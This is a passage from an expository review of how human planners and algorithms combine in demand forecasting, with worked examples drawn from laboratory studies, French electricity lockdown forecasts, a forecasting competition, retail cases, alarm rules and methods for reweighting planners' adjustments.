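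Kremer and his co-authors found that the mistake reduces accuracy more in stable series. A calculation from the original participants' weights explains the difference. A forecaster who used only those weights would have an average squared error about 24% above the minimum in the stable series, but only 7% above it in the unstable one. The participants' forecasts also tended to return to the long-run average in the stable series, which probably reduced the error somewhat.

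These results support the advice to leave a well-calibrated model alone in ordinary weeks. Such a model often covers an established product with fairly steady demand, where people overreact most. Such overreaction may help explain why small adjustments often made forecasts worse at the four supply-chain companies. But the monitoring view also relies on planners to find structural breaks, and the participants were poor at telling from the figures alone whether the level had changed.

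Participants in the experiments had no model forecast to review and no news from outside the series. By contrast, a planner who knows that a discount grocer has opened next door doesn't have to infer the change from three weak weeks. The unstable demand series also changed level every period, whereas a typical structural break is a single, rare jump. The urns were closer to that kind of break.

Making people aware of system neglect can be difficult. Vinakota (2023), in *Remediating system neglect in judgmental demand forecasting*, tested four remedies on online participants, and the one that required the least mental effort worked best. Participants' scores for how they adjusted their forecasts did not correspond to their forecast accuracy, so a company that trains planners should check both.

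### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly good observer raises many false alarms when real changes are rare. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 product-weeks (one product in one week), and a lasting change in demand begins in 200 of them. A planner who catches 80% of these changes finds 160. If the planner also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800 product-weeks, that adds 490 false alarms. Only 160 of the 650 alarms, about one in four, are real.

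Adjusting the forecast after every alarm would then do more harm than good. Suppose each real change moves demand by 100 units, the model is otherwise right on average, and the planner adjusts by the correct 100 units after every alarm. Each real alarm reduces squared error by 10,000 and each false one raises it by 10,000, so total squared error rises by 3.3 million. When adjustments match the size of the real changes, the condition E(*as*) > ½ E(*a*²) means that more than half of the alarms must be real.

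A stricter planner might catch only 60% of the changes but wrongly flag 1% of the quiet weeks. That gives 120 real alarms and 98 false ones, so adjusting after every alarm now reduces squared error, even though the planner misses 40 more changes.

Waiting a week can also help distinguish a lasting change from a chance dip, which will usually have disappeared by then. If the original planner acted only on products flagged two weeks running, and the errors in the two weeks were independent, 128 real alarms and about 25 false ones would remain. About 84% of the alarms would be real, but the planner would respond a week later and miss 32 more changes. Calling the customer may reveal sooner whether the change will last. Automatic alarms involve the same trade-off, though software applies the same threshold to every product.

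### Giving the algorithm the same weight every time

A planner with real outside knowledge has to decide how valuable it is. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong ran an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. The experiment tested whether participants relied less on the algorithm when they had valuable information that it lacked.

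People tended instead to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving each about the same weight from product to product. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting. If *w* is the weight on the planner's own forecast, then

final forecast = *w* × own forecast + (1 − *w*) × model forecast.

Averaging the planner's and model's forecasts with the same weights every time can correct the model too little when the planner has outside knowledge and too much when the planner has none. Suppose the planner's forecast has a weight *w* of 0.4 and the model forecasts 100 units. The planner knows that a customer will order an extra 50 but slightly underestimates ordinary sales, and so forecasts 140. The average is 116, although the best forecast is 150. For another product, the model again forecasts 100, and the planner forecasts 80 from the same sales history, with no outside knowledge.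 The average is 92, although the model's forecast was better.

A better constant weight doesn't solve this. Suppose one product in five is like the first example and the rest are like the second. Leaving out the swings in demand that nobody could foresee, the average squared errors would be:

| Method | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always use the model forecast | 500 |
| Weight of 0.4 on the planner's forecast | 282 |
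| Best constant weight (0.625) | 250 |
| Add 50 only for the known orders | 0 |

Even the best constant weight removes only half of the model's avoidable error. The equal-weight rule that Blattberg and Hoch assessed has this limitation too, because it treats every forecast alike, even though a planner often knows which forecasts are based on a customer's call and which on a feeling about the sales graph.

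Naïve advice weighting raised prediction error by 20% to 61% in the first experiment. In a second experiment, the researchers told people which inputs the algorithm used, an approach called feature transparency. This reduced error by 25%, even without an explanation of how the algorithm combined the inputs. The reduction was substantial, since fully reversing an increase of 20% to 61% would require a reduction of 17% to 38%, though figures from different experiments aren't strictly comparable. In a third experiment, steering people to use only their outside knowledge when they departed from the algorithm reduced error by 34%.

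A list of inputs probably helps because it shows people what they don't need to add, such as the weather and discounts that the European grocer's planners counted twice. A planner who sees that the list includes temperature but not street festivals has a reason to raise the ice cream forecast for a festival but not for hot weather. The list doesn't help the planner estimate how much to raise it.

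People can also double count evidence without adding a new reason. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. Here the term means treating an AI's advice as independent of what a person already knows. Suppose a product usually sells 100 units, but recent weak sales justify a forecast of 80, which is what a model fitted on those sales predicts. A planner who noticed the same weak sales might take the model's forecast as separate confirmation and lower the forecast to 70. But both used the same evidence, so their agreement is no reason to cut further.

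Overconfidence also leads people to give their own forecasts too much weight. In fact-checking experiments, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people responded too little to confident AI predictions, mainly because they overrated the precision of their own information. Distrust of the AI mattered less. If planners are similar, showing them how often their own adjustments fail may help more than praising the model's accuracy.

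### More information about a promotion

Promotions are a good test of whether people can judge the size of an effect, because planners know in advance when one will happen. In *Information use in supply chain forecasting*, Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal (2015) gave participants baseline forecasts for several retail SKUs and asked them to adjust for a coming promotion. Participants used software that resembled what companies use, which showed past sales and written reasons to expect the promotion to do well or badly.

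Participants responded to the amount of information, although each additional item had less effect. They seemed to weigh favourable reasons against unfavourable ones, which is sensible if the reasons are reliable. But five people in a sales meeting may all be repeating one supplier's claim. A planner who counts them as five separate reasons will adjust the forecast too far, as will one who treats the model's agreement as new evidence.

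The size and timing of the last promotion also had a strong influence, though the researchers regarded both as irrelevant to the forecast. A single past promotion is a poor guide because its result includes a lot of luck. Suppose five similar promotions raised sales by 40%, 55%, 65%, 50% and, most recently, 90%. The average is 60%, and the 90% may reflect a sunny week or a competitor running out of stock. If the differences between promotions are all due to chance, a forecast based on the last one has an expected squared error two thirds higher than one based on the average of all five.

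*Use and misuse of information* (2016), a later version of the research, connects the problem with system neglect. Information with no known predictive value can distract forecasters from the usual uplift, which is often the best starting point. When the model leaves out a promotion, a planner may therefore gain more from a table of past uplifts than from more comments from marketing.

Participants consistently underestimated the effect of promotions, despite the reasons they had to adjust. Planners at some companies, by contrast, raised promotion forecasts too far. The participants may have stayed too close to the baseline forecast, since people often adjust too little from a starting number. Company planners also see a baseline, but they have sales targets and colleagues who want the promotion to succeed. This difference makes it more likely that their overforecasting comes partly from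 their jobs and not only from a general weakness in judging promotions. A company therefore can't simply copy a correction from the laboratory, and has to check its own records to see whether its planners adjust too much or too little.

### Staying alert when the model is usually right

Monitoring also depends on attention. When a model is right week after week, a planner has little reason to look closely and may miss the one forecast that needs changing. The best-known experiment on this problem was about hiring, not demand. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so each decision had a correct answer.

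Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work with no AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. The recruiters knew how accurate their AI was. They first judged four applications alone and eight with the AI's help, learning after each whether they had been right. They then judged 32 more without feedback, which provided the main results. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

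Participants with the 85% accurate AI followed its advice more often than those with the 75% accurate AI. They also spent less time on each application, opened fewer sections of it, and were less accurate on average. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people put in less effort.

In theory, a better AI can lead to more mistakes even when the person using it chooses reasonably. Suppose a recruiter can always reach the right answer by checking, but checking is worth the effort only when the risk of error is above 10%. If the AI's advice has a 15% risk of error, the recruiter checks and is always right. If a better AI lowers the risk to 9%, the recruiter accepts its advice and is wrong 9% of the time.

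In the experiment, however, careful checking was far from perfect. The economist Jason Collins calculated the accuracy rates from the paper's results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, gives these figures:

| Support | AI alone | Recruiter's final decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation from the better AI. They were right only 74.4% of the time, so they must have wrongly overruled it on at least one application in ten. They may well have paid too little attention, but their accuracy fell below the AI's because they overruled it. Collins therefore suggests removing people from simple prediction tasks like this one.

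The difference between the two groups of recruiters is also less certain than the paper's title suggests. The groups differed by only one percentage point in correct decisions, though the difference was clearer on a score that also took the recruiters' confidence into account. Collins points out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in several ways. One was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other to have performed "well" and made "some". He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more confident in the results for time and effort.

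Dell'Acqua also estimated that following the better AI's advice more often made recruiters less accurate. That estimate assumes that the AI a recruiter used affected accuracy only by changing how often the recruiter followed its advice. But the two AIs also gave different advice, and recruiters using them spent different amounts of time on the applications, so the estimate can't isolate the effect of following advice.

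Recruiters with more hiring experience did better than the others with the weaker AI but worse with the better and perfect ones, apparently because they relied more on their own judgment. This suggests that when a company replaces an old forecasting system, its most experienced planners may keep making the corrections that the old system needed.

The hiring task differed from demand monitoring in ways that limit the comparison. Recruiters had to decide on every application, and the work took about an hour. A planner can ignore most forecasts and may go for months without finding a real structural break. The engineers who built the AIs also used the survey that supplied the applications, so recruiters had little outside knowledge to add. The experiment can't show whether a planner who relies on a good model would still act on a call from a customer.

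Planners at the retailer that switched to an AI-based model adjusted its forecasts less as the forecasts improved. They may have learned when to trust the model or stopped looking for errors, and the records don't show which. A company could find out by leaving a few known events, such as a large confirmed order, out of the forecasts it shows its planners and counting how many omissions they notice. It would have to put the events back before anyone used the forecasts to place orders.

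Giving people fewer cases is one way to demand less of their attention. In their fact-checking research, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found that the best policy was to automate the cases in which the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who could still see the AI's prediction. For demand forecasts, this could mean sending planners only the products with wide forecast ranges. But a model with no record of a safety recall can give a narrow range for a pushchair that shops are not allowed to sell. Planners therefore also need a way to report what they have heard about products the system hasn't sent them.

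## The 2020 lockdowns and electricity demand

Everybody heard about the March 2020 lockdowns at once, whereas a planner may be the only person in the company who knows that a supermarket will drop a product. The forecasting models had no input for the lockdowns, so if people catch structural breaks that models miss, they should have caught this one easily. The hard part was judging how much electricity demand would change.

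Electricity gives the clearest evidence because meters record nearly everything customers use, while a shop can't record more sales than it has stock. Grid operators also forecast a day ahead and see the result the next day. The Chinese experiment has results from the same spring, but only for one week, with no earlier week for comparison.

### Why a good model failed in France

Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, used the kind of model that their employer EDF, France's main electricity supplier, relies on. This generalised additive model adds up separate effects, such as those of temperature, the day of the week and the time of year. The researchers fitted one version for each half-hour of the day, using data from January 2012 to August 2019. The average forecast error was only 1.39% from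 September 2019 to mid-March 2020. It rose to 4.83% in the first month of lockdown, when nearly all the forecasts were too high.

On Tuesday 24 March 2020, the model's calendar and weather inputs were much like those of any other early-spring Tuesday, and no input recorded that offices and factories had closed. The model also used demand from the day before and the week before, so it captured part of the drop in demand. But its coefficients came from years in which demand jumped every Monday as businesses reopened. In lockdown, weekdays became more like Saturdays, and the model kept predicting a Monday jump that no longer happened.

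A model that uses only past demand avoids some of this problem. The error of the researchers' ARIMA model rose less, from 4.10% before the lockdown to 5.44% during it. The model was still less accurate than the additive model in both periods because it did not account for the weather.

### How a Kalman filter updates the model

The lockdown had produced too few days of data to fit a new model, so the researchers kept the effects they had already fitted and adjusted the weight of each one. They did this with a Kalman filter, a 1960 method for tracking quantities that change over time. The filter updated ten coefficients, but a version with one works the same way.

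Let θ be the number by which the filter multiplies the model's ordinary forecast, and let *y* be actual demand divided by that ordinary forecast. In normal times θ is about 1. Each day has four steps:

1. The filter forecasts demand as θ times the ordinary forecast.
2. Actual demand arrives, and the filter calculates the miss, *y* − θ.
3. It moves θ by a share *w* of the miss, to θ + *w*(*y* − θ).
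4. It updates its uncertainty about θ, which sets the next day's *w*.

The share is *w* = *P* / (*P* + σ²), where *P* is the variance representing uncertainty about θ and σ² is the variance of ordinary daily noise. After each day, *P* becomes (1 − *w*)*P* + *Q*, where *Q* allows for drift in the true coefficient before the next day. The share *w* has the same role as the weight α in the laboratory demand series, where people overreacted to noise and underreacted to real change.

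Suppose the daily noise is 1% and, after years of stable data, the uncertainty about θ is only about 0.3%. Then *w* is about 0.09. If a lockdown cuts demand by 15%, the filter lowers θ from 1 to 0.986, and the next forecast is still almost 14 percentage points too high. If someone instead raises the uncertainty about θ to 10% on the day the lockdown starts, *w* becomes 0.99, and after a single day θ is about 0.85, which is right. If *Q* is zero, *w* then falls to about a half, a third and a quarter on the following days, and θ becomes the average of all the days since the break.

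Obst and colleagues tested a static filter, with *Q* set to zero, and a dynamic one, which allowed for steady drift. They ran each with and without a break, which they created by raising the uncertainty at the start of the lockdown. The average percentage errors were:

| Method | Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
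| Static filter | 1.38% | 4.81% | 2.85% |
| Static filter, break date set by hand | – | 2.79% | 1.59% |
| Dynamic filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Dynamic filter, break date set by hand | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |

Adding the lockdown date cut the first month's error by 42% for the static filter and by 25% for the dynamic one. The researchers did not supply an estimate of the effect's size or direction. A planner who reads a lockdown order similarly knows the date but not the size of the effect. Without adjusting the forecast directly, the planner can use this knowledge by making the model learn faster from that date.

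In the one-coefficient example, this is also much safer than adjusting the forecast. If the break never comes, the filter re-estimates θ from scratch, and the expected squared error is twice its usual level the next day and 1.5 times the day after. A planner who instead cuts the forecast by 15% for a fall that doesn't happen raises the squared error to more than 200 times its usual level.

The French results probably overstate every method's accuracy somewhat. The researchers compared the methods afterwards, when they knew how large the break had been, and used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts.

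### Italy's earlier lockdown

Even the best filter can't improve the forecast for the first day of a lockdown, because it learns only from its past errors. For that day, the researchers turned to Italy, which had locked down on 9 March, about a week before France. They assumed that people in both countries would respond similarly to a stay-at-home order.

The researchers first built a similar model for Italy from data for 2015 to 2019. They adjusted it to Italian demand from 28 February 2020 onwards by fine-tuning, which changes the existing coefficients in small steps and stops before they fit the few new days too closely. The difference between the new and old coefficients was the estimated effect of the lockdown. They then multiplied this difference by the ratio of French to Italian demand and added the result to the French model's coefficients. For example, if France normally uses 1.5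 times as much electricity as Italy, a fall of 4 gigawatts in Italy implies a fall of 6 gigawatts in France.

On 16 and 17 March, the typical error was 1,984 megawatts with the Italian correction, compared with 3,005 for the original model and 2,674 for the dynamic filter with the break. The Italian correction removed about a third of the original model's error before France had any lockdown data of its own.

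People judged that Italy was relevant and decided which parts of the Italian experience to borrow, leaving out the time-of-year effect because it differs too much between countries. The algorithm estimated the size of the change, which would have been difficult to do by eye for each of the 48 half-hours in a day.

The comparison with Italy soon stopped being useful because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand. From mid-April, the model with only the Italian correction had an error of 6.09%, about twice that of the original model. When the researchers also fine-tuned it on French data as they arrived, the error was 1.72%. A planner who borrows an effect from another country or product therefore needs to replace it with local data as soon as any are available.

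### Saturdays, weekends and snow days

Forecasters elsewhere also looked for familiar days that resembled lockdown. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (2021) proposes adding data from earlier weekends to a model's training set to imitate days under stay-at-home orders. In ISO New England's *Forecasting consumer demand during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Mike Knowland, the grid operator's forecasting manager, compares demand during the pandemic to demand on snow days, when schools close and many people are at home. Pandemic demand rose more slowly than usual in the morning and was higher in the afternoon.

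The French researchers tested such a comparison by having the original model forecast every day as if it were a Saturday. In the first month, this gave an error of 6.09%, higher than the unadjusted model's 4.83%. Demand had moved towards the Saturday pattern, but not as far as the Saturday forecasts assumed, so a planner who switched to them would have corrected in the right direction but by too much.

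The Saturday forecasts were useful in combination with others. The researchers used an algorithm that averages a dozen forecasts and keeps shifting weight towards those that have recently improved the average. Adding the Saturday forecasts cut the combination's error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%, the lowest of any method. The other forecasts were too high and the Saturday ones too low, so their errors partly cancelled out. From mid-April, the Saturday forecasts made the combination very slightly worse.

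It is less clear how well people corrected forecasts by hand. EDF's experts had to intervene because the errors were so large. Knowland's team first forecast demand as if there were no pandemic, then adjusted for the changes of the previous days and weeks, much as a Kalman filter does, but with a person choosing *w*. Neither account gives the error of the corrected forecasts.

### Manual changes in a forecasting competition

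A competition the following year provides a better record of the changes people made. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) describes how teams forecast a city's hourly demand for 30 days in January and February 2021, after the pandemic had changed the pattern of demand. Each day the organisers released another day of data, and the teams forecast 16 to 40 hours ahead. Of the 37 teams that entered this stage, 20 finished.

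The benchmark simply repeated demand from the most recent complete day of the same type, such as the last Saturday. Only nine teams clearly beat it. All the leading teams used data from the most recent days, and three of the top four combined several models.

Two of the French researchers won the forecasting competition with an average error of 10.84 megawatts, about 1% of the city's demand. Most of their advantage came from updating their model's coefficients as new data arrived. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021), a linear model with coefficients from before 2020 had an average error of 22.8 megawatts, even with a correction for its latest errors. The error fell to 11.2 megawatts when a Kalman filter quickly adapted the coefficients to new data.

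The winners also kept changing their method during the competition. On 1 February they added forecasts close to the organisers' benchmark to their combination of models, then removed them two days later because they had made their predictions worse. On Monday 8 February they replaced the combination with the single model that had done best over the previous week and seemed to do well on Mondays. They returned to the combination the next day. If they had kept their first method throughout, their average error would have been 10.51 megawatts, about 3% lower. They write that they "should have trusted the aggregation's robustness."

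The 3% gap over 30 days is small and comes from one team, but forecasting experts still made an excellent system slightly worse by reacting to a few days of results. They had no outside knowledge, because the rules banned outside data and the organisers kept the city secret. Most of their changes were the kind that people should avoid according to the monitoring view. They had a firmer basis for lowering the forecast for 5 February, because demand had been unusually low on that date for three years, but the separate effect of that change is unknown.

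The competition also showed that setting a break by hand can make forecasts worse. The winners tested static filters with a break at 1 March 2020, as in the French study. By early 2021, the break had made three of their four models less accurate. It raised the additive model's error from 17.0 to 28.4 megawatts. The break probably made the filter give less weight to data from earlier winters, before it had data from a full winter after the break. A break does more harm in a model with several coefficients, some of which matter mainly in cold weather, than in the one-coefficient example.

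The winners addressed this with a filter called VIKING, which estimates from the data how fast its coefficients should change, so nobody has to supply the date of a break. With the linear model, VIKING had an error of 11.5 megawatts, compared with 13.6 for the dynamic filter with a break set by hand. An algorithm may therefore need little help from someone who knows the date of a break once data from after the break are available.

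### A break without a date

The next break in French demand was more gradual, and no lockdown order marked its start for forecasters. Electricity prices reached a record in late summer 2022, after the war in Ukraine began and several nuclear plants had maintenance problems. Demand that winter was about 10% below its historical trend.

*Forecasting time series with constraints* (Doumèche, Bach and colleagues, 2025) tests a new adaptive method for forecasting electricity demand. Between September 2022 and February 2023, an additive model with fixed effects had an error of 3.0%. Letting the strength of each effect change over time reduced the error to 1.5%. The fixed model consistently overestimated demand, and the updates removed most of that bias. The method also did better than the competition's winner on the 2021 data, with an average error of 9.9 megawatts.

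People still made an important choice about which months to use for tuning the model. Researchers normally choose settings such as the speed of updating by trying them on the months just before the test period. Doumèche and colleagues instead used April and May 2020, because they expected a period with a structural break to be a better guide. As with the use of Italy in 2020, people chose the comparison and the algorithm calculated the numbers.

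### Groceries in the spring of 2020

In shops, demand rose suddenly and stock ran out. Canadian grocery sales in mid-March 2020 were 40% higher than a year earlier, according to Delve, a McGill University publication. The American grocery delivery company Instacart used a machine learning model to predict whether a shop would have an item in stock. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the accuracy of these predictions, by the company's own measure, fell from 93% to 61%. The model predicted availability, not demand, but it failed because demand had changed, as customers who used to buy toilet paper occasionally were emptying the shelves.

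Instacart's engineers noticed the problem when the score fell. They began training the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks. They also updated its predictions every hour rather than every three hours. By June the score had recovered to about 85%. Using less data makes a model react faster but makes its estimates noisier. If daily results are independent, an average over 10 days has twice the variance of an average over 20.

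*Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) advises retailers not to discard all their pre-pandemic data. It also suggests that people adjust a model's inputs, such as growth rates or customer arrivals, and let the model calculate the forecast. This would suit a planner who knows that a shop must limit the number of people inside but doesn't know how the limit will affect demand for each of 20,000 products.

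Forecast errors rose less for packaged consumer goods than for electricity. In France, the original model's percentage error for electricity demand more than tripled. For consumer goods, Inside Logistics' *Pandemic puts paid to demand planning* reports that planning errors rose by 20% and extreme errors by 33%, while service levels fell from 99% to 83%. These figures come from e2open (2021), a software company that sells forecasting tools. Forecasts for single products are poor even in normal times, which leaves less room for a large proportional increase in error and makes a structural break harder to see.

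*Algorithm aversion during disruptions* (Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) studied a distribution centre of a large European online grocer in 2019 and 2020. Its managers could hardly change the demand forecasts, which came from a separate system, but they could change the safety stock, and they did so more during the disruption. The researchers simulated following the algorithm's figures instead and found that the algorithm did significantly better than the managers.

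This counts against the idea that people's judgment becomes more valuable in a crisis, although the managers were setting safety stock, which required judging how uncertain demand was rather than how high it would be. The algorithm calculated safety stock from the spread of past forecast errors, and versions that let this spread change over time did even better.

### An automatic alarm

Instacart's engineers were watching one model. A company with 10,000 products needs software to watch the errors, and a common method is the cumulative sum. Let *z*(*t*) be the forecast error in period *t*, divided by its usual standard deviation. The software keeps a running total,

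*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*),

and sounds an alarm when *S* exceeds a threshold *h*. The allowance *k* makes the total shrink in ordinary periods, and the maximum stops it from going below zero. A second total with the signs reversed catches errors in the other direction.

Suppose *k* = 0.5, *h* = 5, and demand shifts so that every error is 2 standard deviations. The total grows by 1.5 each period, to 1.5, 3, 4.5 and then 6, which exceeds *h* and triggers the alarm in the fourth period. A single error of 4 standard deviations followed by normal periods raises the total to only 3.5, and it then falls back toward zero. Most one-off shocks therefore don't trigger the alarm, although people often overreact to them.

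In the first two days of lockdown, the French model's typical error was about 2.8 times its normal level. If errors of that size had continued in the same direction, the total would have passed 5 on the third day and set off the alarm. An adaptive model's errors would have shrunk as it learned, so it might never have set off the alarm, but in that case it would also have needed less correction by experts.

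The alarm takes much longer to detect a change in a single product's sales. Suppose a shampoo's weekly sales normally differ from the forecast by 20%, and a new competitor permanently takes 15% of its sales. The shift is only 0.75 standard deviations, so the total grows by about 0.25 a week, and the alarm takes four or five months. A planner who hears about the competitor in the first week would be months ahead of the software. For French electricity demand, that lead would have been only a few days.

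If the errors are independent and follow a bell-shaped curve, a product with both totals running has a false alarm about once in 465 periods. For 10,000 products, that is a little over 20 false alarms a week, compared with about 500 from a planner who wrongly flagged 5% of the products. False alarms are more frequent if the model tends to miss in the same direction for several weeks, as many models do.

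A planner who knows the date of an event can also get the company an earlier warning without guessing the size of the effect. If a lockdown or a competitor's opening is due in a certain week, the company can start the alarm's total at 2.5 that week. A shift of 2 standard deviations then raises the total to 4 in the first period and 5.5 in the second, which sets off the alarm. If nothing happens, the total usually falls back to zero within a few weeks.

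Import tariffs, such as those the United States introduced in 2025, also have a known date and an unknown effect on demand, but customers may buy early to avoid them. Suppose a product normally sells 100 units a month, then sells 130 in the month before a tariff and 80 in the first month after it starts. A fast-learning model that moves halfway towards the latest figure would forecast 115 for that first month and miss by 35 units, while a model that excluded the surge would forecast 100 and miss by 20. The planner can help most here by marking the surge as temporary, so that the model doesn't learn from it.

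## Rules for screening and resizing corrections

When a planner marks a pre-tariff surge as temporary, the planner supplies a fact and the software does the arithmetic. Companies can divide the work similarly for ordinary corrections. Some methods require less input from the planner or resize the planner's correction, while others accept or reject each correction unchanged. All are meant to keep the planner's outside knowledge and remove the noise that comes with it.

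### Asking only for what the model lacks

Companies usually ask people how high demand will be. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, propose asking only how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm doesn't use. An algorithm then takes the answer as one of its inputs. Even a planner whose own forecasts are worse than the algorithm's can improve the final forecast.

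Ibrahim and colleagues prove that when people make random errors, predictions are more accurate if experts estimate only how much their outside knowledge should change the forecast, instead of making a whole forecast. A whole forecast contains errors from both reading the sales history and judging the outside knowledge, and the algorithm requires human input only for the second.

Suppose a planner's outside knowledge is typically worth 50 units up or down, and the planner misjudges it by a random 40. To give a whole forecast, the planner must also read the sales history, and does so with a random error of 60. The algorithm can subtract its own forecast from the planner's, but the 60-unit error stays in the difference. Let *V* be the average square of the knowledge and *N* the average square of the planner's errors. If the algorithm gives the answer the best possible weight, the remaining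 squared error is

*V* × *N* / (*V* + *N*),

leaving out swings in demand that nobody could foresee. The model alone leaves an error of 2,500. A whole forecast from the planner reduces it to about 1,690, and an answer to the narrower question reduces it to about 980. A planner who read the sales history without random error would do equally well with either question.

### Six methods in the laboratory

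In that example, the right weight for the planner's answer was also known. In practice, the algorithm has to learn it from past answers. *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) tested two ways of learning the weight against four established methods. A patent application, *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), reprints the study in full.

Their new method, Human-Guided Learning, needs only a yes or no from the planner about whether a special event is coming. The software then calculates

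forecast = α₀ + α₁ × model forecast + α₂ × event,

where "event" is 1 if the planner reports one and 0 otherwise. It fits the three coefficients to past demand by linear regression and refits them after every period, so α₂ becomes its estimate of what such an event is worth. A related method, Integrative Judgment Learning, puts the planner's adjustment in units where "event" stands, so α₂ becomes a multiplier for the planner's adjustments.

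In the experiment, 353 American undergraduates forecast demand for a product. Demand rose by five units a period, with random noise of at most three units. In some periods, a special event added 35 to 47 units. Participants learned beforehand that an event was coming and saw how likely each size was. The model's forecast included the exact trend but not the events.

| Method | What it took from the participant | What the software did | Error |
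|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adjustment | New forecast, made after seeing the model's | Nothing | 0.38 |
| Quantitative correction | Forecast made without the model's | Corrected for average past error | 0.56 |
| Forecast combination | Forecast made without the model's | Averaged it equally with the model's | 0.43 |
| Input to model-building | Event's effect in units | Added it to the model forecast | 0.49 |
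| Integrative Judgment Learning | Event's effect in units | Reweighted it using past results | 0.31 |
| Human-Guided Learning | Whether an event was coming | Estimated the effect | 0.31 |

The scores cover only periods with an event. Each score is an average error divided by the average error of a naive forecast that repeats the last period's demand. Both learning methods had an error 18% lower than that of plain adjustment.

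Two of the methods asked participants to estimate the event's effect in units, but the error was 0.49 when the software simply added the estimate and 0.31 when it reweighted it. Asking a narrower question is therefore not enough unless the software also weights the answer well. Brau and colleagues argue that people focus on how large an event might be and think too little about how reliable their information is.

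Half of the last 20 periods in the experiment had an event, and the events were all of similar size, so the learning methods had plenty to learn from. A retailer may see a comparable event only twice a year.

In a second experiment, with 95 participants, ordinary demand was noisier and events added 35 to 95 units. Everyone entered plain adjustments, and the researchers calculated the reweighted and Human-Guided Learning forecasts afterwards, counting any adjustment as a report of an event. The error was 0.89 for plain adjustment, 0.47 with reweighting and 0.60 with Human-Guided Learning.

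That may explain why Human-Guided Learning fell behind. Suppose a participant correctly adds 60 units for each of ten events and also nudges the forecast by 3 units in five ordinary periods. The software counts 15 events with an average effect of about 40 units, so it forecasts about 20 units too few for each real event and about 40 too many for each nudged ordinary period. A method that uses the size of the adjustment hardly reacts to the nudges. A company that adopts Human-Guided Learning should therefore give planners a separate button for marking events rather than infer events from their adjustments.

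### A planner who adjusts twice too much

The difference between the two learning methods is easiest to see with a single planner's record. Here are six past promotions that the model left out:

| Promotion | Planner's adjustment | Demand minus model forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +80 | +35 |
| 2 | +120 | +65 |
| 3 | +100 | +45 |
| 4 | +60 | +35 |
| 5 | +140 | +70 |
| 6 | +100 | +50 |

The planner's adjustments were about twice what each promotion needed. The best multiplier *k* is the sum of the products of the two columns divided by the sum of the squared adjustments, or 32,000 / 64,000 = 0.5. The squared errors add up to 16,100 both for the model alone and with the full adjustments, so a manager comparing the two would conclude that the planner had no useful information. Halving the adjustments reduces the total to 100.

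For the next promotion, the planner enters +120. A simple version of the reweighting method adds 60 units. Human-Guided Learning ignores the 120 and adds 50, the average effect of the past six promotions. On this record, a constant 50 leaves a total squared error of 1,100. Reweighting would have done better because this planner could tell the bigger promotions from the smaller ones. If the sizes of the adjustments had been haphazard, the constant 50 would have been the better choice.

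Six promotions give only a rough estimate of the multiplier. If demand normally swings by about 30 units for reasons unrelated to promotions, the standard error of *k* is 30/√64,000, or about 0.12, so the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.26 to 0.74. With only one past adjustment of 100 units, the standard error would be 0.3, and it would be hard to tell whether the planner should be ignored or is exactly right.

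### The same methods at a retailer

Brau and colleagues also applied the two learning methods to nearly 4 million weekly forecasts from a large retailer, covering February to September 2020. The retailer had just introduced a machine learning system, and planners could change its forecasts if they gave a reason. The researchers fitted a separate regression for each of ten reasons.

On the same error scale as in the laboratory, the system's forecasts scored 1.02, the planners' adjusted forecasts 1.04, and both learning methods 0.96. The planners' adjustments made the forecasts slightly worse, but the learning methods reduced the system's error by 6% when they used those adjustments as an input.

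Human-Guided Learning did better than reweighting for the two most common reasons planners adjusted forecasts. They had made 190,935 adjustments for discounted prices and 72,000 for phantom inventory (stock that exists in the records but not on the shelf). This result fits the idea that software estimates an event's effect better than people do once it has enough examples.

But the regressions also rescale the system's own forecast through α₀ and α₁. If a new system kept forecasting too high in the spring of 2020, the regressions would have corrected that without the planners. The study includes no regression without the planners' input, so it can't show how much of the 6% came from the planners' knowledge. In the main laboratory experiment, the model already had the trend right, so the gain there must have come from the participants.

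*Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* extends Human-Guided Learning with the previous week's sales, whether the planner intervened the week before, and a measure of past performance. On 1.9 million forecasts for 121 products, the extended method's average percentage error was 42.9%, compared with 53.3% for the machine learning system and 54.3% after planners' adjustments.

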